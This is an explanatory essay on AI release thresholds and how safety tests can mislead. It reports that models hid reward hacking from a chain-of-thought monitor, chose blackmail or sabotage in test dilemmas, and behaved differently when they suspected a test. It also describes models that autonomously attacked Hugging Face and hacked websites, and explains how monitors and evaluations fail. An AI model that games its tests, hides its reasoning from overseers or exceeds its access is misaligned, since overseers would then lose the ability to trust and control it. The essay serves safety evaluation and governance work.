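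A limit on loss would also give developers a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning. That stage has alignment problems of its own, so the limit could push developers towards a riskier way of improving AI. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. If so, these AI researchers could probably build even smarter systems while staying within the limit.

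Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies could game the measure. Their extreme example is a model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite, although it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but others are subtler. If a company trained on a different objective or changed how it divides text into tokens, it could be unclear whether it was evading the limit or had an innocent reason.

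Even when developers are honest, the same loss can mean different things at different companies, because they use different sets of tokens and different training data. OpenAI's curve may itself mix two sets of tokens, because the company changed them between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It's not clear whether the published figures correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Mowshowitz cites, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits to using only a small amount of test text. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily create a shared test set, which would solve part of the problem.

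Choosing the number is also hard. Pachocki acknowledges that loss is detached from tests of specific abilities and that nobody knows how low it can go. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk quoted by Mowshowitz, adds that no one predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A limit of 0.70 would therefore be based on a guess about what models can do at that level. A developer could learn more by testing each model's abilities as the loss falls, but then the developer would be using those tests, not the loss, to decide when to stop.

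Finally, developers would keep finding better training methods while waiting at a limit. When the limit rose, or if one company broke it, they could use them all at once and catch up quickly. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because the delay gains time and developers might lift the limits gradually. They would prefer a version that also restricts research into better pretraining methods, and they want a reasonable third party to enforce it, though Pachocki's post does not name one.

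Loss seems better suited to triggering early tests than to deciding whether to release a model. A developer could measure it as soon as pretraining ends and, if it is below an agreed level, require full capability tests and stronger monitoring of later training. A model above that level would still need the usual tests before release, because o3 shows how much capability a model can gain without any fall in loss.

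## What happens to a metric once a release depends on it?

Once a release depends on a metric, people have a strong reason to improve the number, and they can often do so without making the model safer. Companies could game a limit on perplexity or on any other metric used this way.

The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. The Bank of England had relied on a stable statistical relationship between interest rates and the amount of money people held, but this relationship broke down in the early 1970s. Goodhart wrote that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", which is now known as Goodhart's law. In 1976, the psychologist Donald Campbell similarly wrote that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the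 more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid private contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test.

For AI models, the right remedy depends on how the number came to be misleading. The developer may have picked a version that was lucky on the test, or trained the model on something close to the test. The model may also have behaved better because it recognised the test. (A developer can also leave the model alone and change the threshold.)

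### Picking the luckiest version

Suppose a developer trains 20 candidate versions of a model, tests each on 500 prompts and plans to release the one with the fewest failures. All 20 truly fail 1% of the time, so each should fail about five times. The chance that a particular candidate fails at most once is

0.99^500 + 500 × 0.01 × 0.99^499 ≈ 0.7% + 3.3% = 4.0%

and the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

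1 − (1 − 0.040)^20 ≈ 56%

Suppose 20 release candidates each have a true failure rate of 1%, and each is tested on 500 prompts. A gate requires the upper confidence bound on the failure rate to be below 1%. A candidate with one failure passes, because its upper bound is about 0.95%. The gate would wrongly pass any given candidate only 4% of the time, but it would pass at least one of the 20 more than half the time. On average, the best candidate would have 1.4 failures, a measured rate of 0.28%, even though its true rate is 1%.

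The developer can fix this by testing the chosen model again on 500 fresh prompts. It will fail about five times on average, and its chance of failing at most once is back to 4%. Rerunning the original prompts doesn't work, because the model may have been chosen because those prompts happened to miss its weaknesses.

The developer could instead give every candidate a stricter test. To keep the overall chance of a false pass at 5%, the developer can allow each candidate a 0.25% chance, which takes about 600 prompts without a failure, or 12,000 prompts for all 20. Retesting the winner takes far fewer prompts, but the developer has to decide in advance how many retests to allow. If the winner fails and the developer retests the runner-up, and so on down the list, the chance that one of the 20 eventually passes is 56% again.

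The effect is smaller when the candidates are snapshots from a single training run, since these tend to fail on the same prompts. Real candidates also differ in how safe they are, so choosing the one with the lowest score is still sensible, but that score is a poor estimate of its failure rate. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it took snapshots throughout training but reports results for the final one unless it states otherwise. This rule prevents the company from reporting whichever snapshot scored best on each test.

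Selection can also create a false trend. If the developer compares the selected model's original score with a fresh test of the previous model, the failure rate may seem to fall from 1% to 0.28% even though the true rate hasn't changed. Using fresh tests for both models removes the problem.

### Training on the measure

In reinforcement learning, a model may find shortcuts that earn a high grade without doing the task properly. Developers can often catch this because the model discusses the shortcut in its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning too.

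By the end of the run, words associated with shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

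If the 26% rise reflects the true number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start of training there were 126 at the end. A monitor that catches every shortcut the model mentions and no others would catch 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126, so it would report a 10% fall. Versions can still be compared using a monitor that always misses the same share of failures, but here training changed that share, so the reported trend would be in the wrong direction.

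The run was small and Google did not use it for any production model, so it is evidence that this can happen but doesn't show how often. Google cites it as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally let graders see the reasoning of models they later released. OpenAI found no clear sign that its models' reasoning had become less informative. The safety research organisation Redwood Research mostly agrees in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning). Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such accidents give a misleading picture of how well current models are aligned, because they may hide ways the models game their tests.

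Training on cases that resemble a test can have a similar effect. One of Anthropic's tests puts a model in fictional dilemmas where it can achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tried several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to behave better.

| Training data | Misbehaviour on the dilemmas |
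|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics and values | about 3% |
| About three times as much of this improved data | about 1% |

Training on these similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common.

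Training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice worked better than training on dilemmas similar to those in the test. It achieved the same improvement on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model also did better on a separate audit. A gate that required a rate below 2% on the test dilemmas would have passed both models, and the committee could not have told from the test score which was safer in other situations.

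Something like this happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released after training it on dilemmas similar to those in the blackmail test. The model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training, it still misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models.

Anthropic trained these models on tens of thousands of new scenarios that Claude wrote to be similar in structure to the test prompts, but not on the test prompts themselves. Even if a developer keeps the exact test prompts out of training, it still needs a different kind of test to check whether the improvement carries over to other situations.

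Training directly on a test makes more sense when the fault is narrow. Kutasov and colleagues give the example of a particular jailbreak. If the model learns to resist it, the model has learned almost everything the test was meant to measure.

### When a model recognises the test

A score can also mislead because the model recognizes or suspects that it is being tested. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that control robots, provides some of the most recent measurements. In hazardous tasks with visible reasoning, the models suspected a test in 19% of episodes with a single exchange and in 6% of those where they acted step by step and saw the results. Most of the suspicion came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Two other openly available models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected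 a test.

This does not prove that suspicion made the models safer, because an especially blatant hazard may both look like a test and be easy to refuse. *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test where the correct behaviour might be to refuse, but then carried out the unsafe instruction.

Experiments that add or remove a model's suspicion that it is being tested are better evidence of cause, but their results conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, adding or removing such thoughts from a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. In another, doing the same to openly available reasoning models had at most a small effect on their answers. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*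 (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to say it was being tested made it more likely, in some cases, to misbehave in scenarios that tempted it to. The effect probably varies between models, so a developer would have to measure it for each one.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model might act harmfully in a simulation because it has worked out that its actions there have no real consequences. The test would then overstate the risk and could cause a false alarm.

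Low figures are hard to interpret because models don't always mention their suspicions. For instance, *SayDo* found no sign of suspicion in Claude Fable 5.2, but it had only summaries of that model's reasoning.

For a gate, what matters is how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test. Suppose that suspicion caused the whole difference in DeepSeek's results, and that the model never suspects a test in real use. Its unsafe rate there would be 39%. If it suspected a test in 20% of test episodes, the measured rate would be

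0.2 × 24% + 0.8 × 39% = 36%

A release decision would be based on a figure three points too low. But if the next version also suspected a test 20% of the time and reacted in the same way, the bias would cancel out and the trend would correctly show no change. If the next version suspected a test half the time, its measured rate would be 31.5%, and the developer would see an improvement that did not exist.

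Test recognition can distort safety trends because larger models tend to be better at it, according to research Kaplan cites in the study of drift in models' behaviour. Safety training can also increase it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses training by OpenAI and Apollo Research that made models act covertly less often but also made them more aware of their situation, so some of the measured improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests. The same doubt applied to OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol, so it mattered that the improvement held up in tasks where neither model showed signs of test awareness.

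Running more test prompts does not solve the problem. Kaur observes that if a model follows a single policy whenever it infers that it is under test, there is a limit to what all the tests together can reveal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an unsafe model recognises every test and behaves perfectly. An unsafe model then has at least a 10% chance of a clean result, however many prompts the developer runs. A clean result can therefore cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of ten at most. Someone who started with even odds should still think there is at least a 9% chance that the model is unsafe, even after ten million clean prompts.

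Kaplan mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. That seems reasonable, and a release gate should allow for it. When a test is unusable, a gate that only blocks failing models lets the model through, while a gate that requires positive evidence of safety leaves the developer still needing that evidence.

### Can the pressure be useful?

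A defender of release thresholds could reply that the pressure on a metric is intended. A developer that cannot release a model until it passes a safety test has a strong reason to find out why the model fails, and the cause may be a real fault in the model.

*Teaching Claude Why* gives this reply some support. After Anthropic found that Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail in the fictional dilemmas, Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the safety training was largely at fault, because it was almost entirely ordinary chat and rarely involved a model using tools to act. Adding descriptions of tools to that training substantially reduced the misbehaviour, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. In one experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how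 the model should behave. Investigating the test results thus led Anthropic to a real gap in its training, and to methods that also worked in situations unlike the test.

Removing such pressure can also do harm, as the case of BP's Texas City refinery suggests. Process-safety work there reportedly began to decline when the measure stopped affecting bonuses.

But Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on cases like the test. They noticed the limits of this approach because they had separate audits and time to keep looking. A team one week from release, with a gate based only on the dilemmas, would have had little reason to continue once the score reached 1%. Pressure to pass a gate is more likely to lead to a real repair if the model must also improve on a test that the team did not train for.

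### Protecting the release test

The most useful protection is a held-out test that the developer doesn't use for training or for choosing between candidates. Independent testers and separate metrics for training and release can help keep the test held out, though each works better against some problems than others.

| Protection | Lucky selection | Training on the measure | Recognition of the test |
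|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh prompts of the same kind | Corrects it | Exposes memorised answers, but not narrow learning | Little help |
| Held-out test of a different kind | Corrects it | Can expose narrow learning | Helps only if it resembles real use |
| Independent testers | Help if they report every result | Help if they keep their tests private | Little help without access to the model's internal activity |
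| Separate metrics for training and release | No help alone | Prevent direct training on the release metric | No help alone |

A held-out test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a model fails and the developer retrains it until it passes, the test has guided the training, even if none of its prompts entered the training data. The developer then needs another test for the release decision. It therefore makes sense to use the release test rarely and rely on other metrics for daily work on the model. Those metrics can be trend signals, but a team that keeps whatever training method lowers a metric is optimising that metric too.

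Separate metrics work only if they measure different things. Scores on two differently named sets of blackmail scenarios would probably rise and fall together if a model trained on one of them. The advice conversations and automated audits in *Teaching Claude Why* are a better pair, because the training and the release test would share a goal but little else. Keeping the metrics separate means the developer has to leave some good training data unused, which may not be worth it for a narrow fault such as a known jailbreak.

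Independent testers can stop a developer from reporting only its best result, and they have less reason to want the model to pass. They can also check how the developer interprets its mistakes, as Redwood Research did for OpenAI. But testers who depend on the developer for access may still feel pressure to be lenient. A model can also recognise an outsider's test as easily as the developer's.

One promising way to check whether a model recognises a test is to adjust its internal activity. Kaplan describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. A developer could run a release test with and without this kind of adjustment and publish both results. If the adjusted model failed much more often, the committee would have good reason to distrust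 the ordinary score. A small difference would be less informative, because the adjustment might not have removed the model's awareness of the test. Outside testers could do the same only if the developer gave them access to the model's internals.

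## What did developers decide when their tests could no longer rule a danger out?

Developers usually clear a model of a dangerous ability by showing that it fails at something easier. This stops working when the model does well on the easier tests, because passing them doesn't show whether it has the dangerous ability. Anthropic and OpenAI both reached this point in 2026. Anthropic asked its staff what they thought and cleared the model, while OpenAI treated its model as dangerous until it knew more.

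### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 staff

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case that identified the most pressing risks from a model with goals of its own and explained how the company had reduced them. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

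Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, states that Opus 4.6 had saturated, or nearly saturated, most of the tasks in one internal set of AI research tests. On another set, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, but the model scored 0.613. The tests' designer had chosen the 0.6 threshold by judgment. Anthropic also looked at the pace of progress, which seemed steady, but had low confidence in that estimate.

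Anthropic's decision about Opus 4.6 therefore depended mainly on a survey. It asked 16 technical staff whether, within three months, better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work through long tasks) could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none thought this more likely than not. They said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task alone and lacked the organisational context to set priorities. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low.

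Five of the 16 at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this person as a no.

METR reviewed this part of the report in spring 2026, with access to some unpublished evidence. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agrees that the risk was very low but finds the evidence inadequate to show it. One of its main objections is that the lowest option on the answer scale was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The result would have looked the same whether all 16 respondents privately put the chance at 40% or at 0.1%. METR recommends adding an option such as "very unlikely (<1%)", or letting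 people write in any percentage.

METR considers the small sample a minor problem. If the 15 people who answered were a random sample of technical staff, up to 18% of all technical staff could still disagree with them, at 95% confidence. A larger survey would reduce that figure, but it would not help if the staff shared a mistaken view of the model. Based on its own controlled trials with software developers, METR doubts that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their work. It is especially sceptical that they can judge how capable a model could be with better tools when they have not used it for long.

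The framing may have influenced the answers too. Staff were told at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so it could correct only answers that overstated the risk. If two of the other 11 had been picturing a harder job than the one described, nobody would have found out. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

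METR also thinks ruling out full automation is not enough. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating an important field of research. Without that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. So Anthropic's decision was probably right, but some of the best evidence for it appeared only after the release.

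Anthropic had been more cautious about biological weapons in 2025. In a trial with Claude Opus 4, people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using the model without its safeguards scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points, against 25% for those with only the internet. The first score is 2.53 times the second, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. But if the 13 points are a margin of error, the true ratio could be from about 2 to 3, and error in the 25% would widen that range. Anthropic was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for stronger safeguards, so it applied them.

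Anthropic took a partial precaution with Opus 4.6 as well, publishing a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work. It had promised such a report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying only on subjective assessments. The report was close to the affirmative case that crossing the threshold would have required.

### OpenAI's Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments. The announcement gives no scores. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human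 help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches this level, and OpenAI began applying them to Astra without knowing whether it had. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent and arranged for government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

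Part of the slowdown had a different cause. Fortune (2026) reported that models OpenAI was testing had autonomously planned and carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face in July. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller runs. It is hard to tell how much OpenAI would have slowed down because of the test results alone.

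Before July, OpenAI did not monitor all training runs in which models used tools. Under its new monitoring system, detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. If a model seems to have broken a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

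On 1 September, OpenAI said it would release Astra soon but give only a handful of partners access to its most advanced cyber capabilities. It acknowledged that this restriction would also prevent some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it described the model in the system card as its first to reach the Critical level.

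The precaution of treating Astra as over the threshold was justified, because OpenAI later concluded that the model had crossed it. Once OpenAI accepted that Astra could carry out such attacks, the release decision depended on how well the safeguards worked, and the framework sets no maximum failure rate for them. As part of its evidence, OpenAI tested the safeguards on its public products and concluded that they would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. This is weak evidence that they would stop attacks nobody has seen, because OpenAI already understood that one.

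### Anthropic raises its misalignment rating

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, a week after the Astra announcement. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that in one set of tests, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites three times. Anthropic noticed only after the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

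Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a risk rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. Like an upper confidence bound, the new rating allows for what the company might have missed. Unlike a confidence bound, it isn't a number that readers can compare with a limit. Mowshowitz, who would lean towards "medium", points out that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" or "medium".

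No release rule depended on the change, so in practice the rating was a trend signal. Anthropic did not slow development broadly. It decided not to release a more capable internal model, which it calls Model 2, but the published accounts do not link this decision to the rating. Mowshowitz suggests Model 2 may be specialised for internal work, or Anthropic may consider it too dangerous to release.

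According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also revised one of February's ratings from very low to low. The revision is in the report's section on chemical and biological weapons. In the same section, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million chats with contractors, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported. The filters were off from May 2025 to April 2026, which is probably why Anthropic revised the rating. A test of how well the filters work could not have revealed this, because nobody had turned them on.

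For automated research, Anthropic now has a test, CoBench, as well as its staff's opinions. CoBench measures how many past technical problems at Anthropic a model can trace to their root cause, excluding those that Claude Mythos Preview solves reliably. Model 2 scored 62.8%, up from 50.3% for the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. A preset score is easier to check than a survey, but Anthropic still had to judge what score would correspond to full replacement, as with the 0.6 line for Opus 4.6.

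### Two thresholds in new words

Anthropic had also reworded two of its capability thresholds before the August report. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026).

| | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Novel weapons: what the model does | "Significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with experts | Replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need |
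| Novel weapons: how much harm | "Far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | "Comparable to or worse than" COVID-19 |
| Automated research: what must happen | A model could fit two years of AI progress into one | Models could replace all Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of progress doubles, plausibly because of automation |
| Automated research: normal pace | AI progress from 2018 to 2024 | The pace expected without significant help from AI, or the fastest sustained pace seen without it, whichever is higher |

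Anthropic changed its weapons threshold in May to match the threat it was most concerned about. The new threshold is stricter in one way and looser in another. A model that could replace a top specialist in making a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 would cross the new threshold but not the old one. A model that halved the time an expert team needed to make something far worse, without replacing any specialist, would probably cross only the old one. Mowshowitz accepts replacing scarce experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one.

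Anthropic acknowledged in April that its February wording for automated research could be read to mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. The difference mattered because, in the survey about Opus 4.6, the median staff estimate was that the model had raised their productivity by 100%, which is a doubling. Estimates ranged from 30% to 700%. Anthropic clarified that it had meant the pace of progress, which by its own measurements had not doubled.

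In July, Anthropic also decided that AI could be responsible for more than half of the progress in capabilities without crossing the threshold. Suppose a capability score has been rising by 15 points a year and would now slow to 7 without AI's help, but AI keeps it at 15. Anthropic would not count this because progress might continue at the same pace, and the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement.

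### Should a threshold bind when it looks wrong?

Mowshowitz thinks developers should honour their thresholds even when they believe that crossing one "should not count", because commitments exist for such cases. A company in a hurry to release a model will always find reasons why the rule does not apply. Mowshowitz accepts some changes, since nobody would write strict rules if they could never loosen them, but thinks it should be much harder to change a rule than it is now, especially when a decision is pending.

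Mowshowitz no longer takes the frameworks literally. He thinks that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would probably change the threshold or find another way to ignore it, and that it would probably treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed even if the model was technically below. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to him to have made good release decisions so far, but he worries about what happens when their judgment is wrong.

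Anthropic's main reply is that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests should decide. It also argues that the old rules gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund find much of this persuasive in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), a post on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The views in the post are their own.

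Williams and Freund reacted negatively to version 3 at first because Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and a footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic had kept the promise and relied on the footnote, it would have had an incentive to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund would rather a company be honest about its constraints than retain commitments it won't follow.

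They also worry that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Another worry is that some of the many companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's may use its change as an excuse to weaken theirs without adding anything like its Risk Reports.

The history of the entry-level threshold supports Mowshowitz's side. Anthropic dropped it in February, along with the duty to write an affirmative case, when its tests could barely rule out that a model had crossed it. By August, Mowshowitz reports, substantial numbers of Anthropic's engineers thought its models might be able to fully replace junior staff within several months. If the threshold still existed, whether a model had crossed it would now be a serious question. Anthropic's latest rewording also took effect only a week before 15 July, the cut-off date for the August report. The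 timing does not show that Anthropic changed the wording to clear a particular model, and Mowshowitz finds the new wording acceptable. But Anthropic could remove the suspicion by assessing any pending model under both the old and new wording.

Opus 4.6 also shows why Anthropic wants flexibility. A rule that treated any score above 0.6 as crossing the threshold would have applied to a model that, as METR agrees, could not automate research. But this false alarm would have done little harm, because the rule would have required only an affirmative case, and Anthropic wrote something similar anyway. A false alarm that halted development would be far more disruptive, and a company would have a much stronger reason to argue against complying.

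It therefore seems more useful to decide in advance what happens when the evidence is inconclusive than to specify the exact test. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4 when it could not rule out the need for them, and OpenAI did much the same with Astra. A rule like this can still apply when the tests change. But the company still has to decide whether a danger has been ruled out, and METR found that decision poorly supported for Opus 4.6.

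### Safety cases

Developers can open such a judgment to criticism by making a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In August 2026, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than its current framework, and in September it moved towards safety cases.

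The misalignment part of Anthropic's August report is built in much the same way. It divides the risk into three kinds: misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each kind,

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

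Anthropic then argues for several claims about these quantities, including that severe, broad misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed and that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly.

In an argument like this, test results support particular claims, so a critic can ask what would follow if one of those claims was wrong. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if its models did have strong covert abilities. The evidence that they don't comes largely from tests, and a model with such abilities might recognise the tests and hide what it can do. Mowshowitz also disputes the claim that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent harm from broad misalignment that nobody had noticed, because if Anthropic had missed the problem, its safeguards would probably miss it too.

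An argument with many steps can also seem stronger than it is. If a conclusion depends on five independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%. Shared weaknesses make the probability for a real argument hard to calculate, because one mistake about covert abilities could undermine several claims at once. Mowshowitz had expected better arguments and was slightly less confident that the risk was low after reading the report.

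A safety case can determine whether a model is released only if someone can reject it. Under Anthropic's policy, the company's own leaders usually decide whether an argument is good enough, which Williams and Freund describe as Anthropic grading its own homework. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, but it did not request one for the August report. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should ultimately judge whether developers' arguments are adequate.

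In its review of the February report, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not the argument for it. If METR's approval had been required, the report would have gone back to Anthropic for better evidence. METR began its official review on 6 March and delivered it on 27 April, when Opus 4.6 was already in public use. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not. METR wants future agreements to limit the company to redacting sensitive information.

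## How should a pass mark for a release be set?

A pass mark should depend on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to hold back a safe one. If it would be 100 times worse, a release committee should accept only about a 1% chance that the model is unsafe. The committee can then calculate how many tests it needs, but the factor of 100 is a judgment about how much harm people should have to risk for an earlier release.

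### From costs to a number of tests

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is unsafe. Count the cost of a needless delay as 1 and the cost of releasing an unsafe model as 100. Releasing the model has an expected cost of 0.1 × 100 = 10, and holding it back has an expected cost of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the committee should hold it back. The two costs are equal when the odds that the model is unsafe are 1 to 100. In general, if a false pass costs L times as much as a false alarm, Kaur shows that the committee should release the model only if

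odds that the model is unsafe ≤ 1/L

Test results multiply the odds that the committee started with (the prior odds) by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of those results from an unsafe model divided by their probability from a safe one. The results are therefore strong enough for a release if

likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(L × prior odds)

If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as holding back a safe one (L = 100), and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, it should pass only if the test results are at most 1/100 as likely to come from an unsafe model as from a safe one. If a safe model fails half as often as an unsafe one, this takes 915 prompts in a row without a failure when the unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts, and about 92,000 when it fails on 1 in 10,000.

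The number of prompts depends much less on L. Raising L from 100 to 10,000 only doubles it, from 915 to about 1,830. Two people who disagree a hundredfold about how bad a false pass would be may therefore roughly agree on how much testing to do, provided they agree on the failure rate that would make the model unsafe.

The prior odds are easier to abuse. A committee that puts the chance that a model is unsafe at 1% needs only two clean prompts under this rule, so a confident developer could justify almost no testing. Kaur wants developers to publish the loss ratio and prior odds with their results, which would at least let outsiders object. Starting every new model at even odds is crude, but it prevents a company from passing a model because it was optimistic about the model's safety.

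Requiring a clean run would block almost every safe model in this example, because a safe model, which fails on 0.5% of prompts, has only about a 1% chance of answering 915 prompts without a failure. A pass mark based on the likelihood ratio can allow for failures. The unsafe model is twice as likely to fail on any prompt, so each failure doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, and it takes about 138 more clean prompts to offset it. One failure in 1,053 prompts is therefore as reassuring as none in 915.

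### What a pass mark lets through

Under a rule such as "at most 2 failures in 1,000 prompts", a model's chance of passing falls gradually as its true failure rate rises, so a model with a true rate above 0.2% can still pass. The table compares this rule with two others.

| True failure rate | No failures in 1,000 | At most 2 in 1,000 | At most 20 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 61% | 99% | over 99.9% |
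| 0.1% | 37% | 92% | 99.8% |
| 0.2% | 14% | 68% | 56% |
| 0.3% | 5% | 42% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 0.7% | 12% | under 0.1% |

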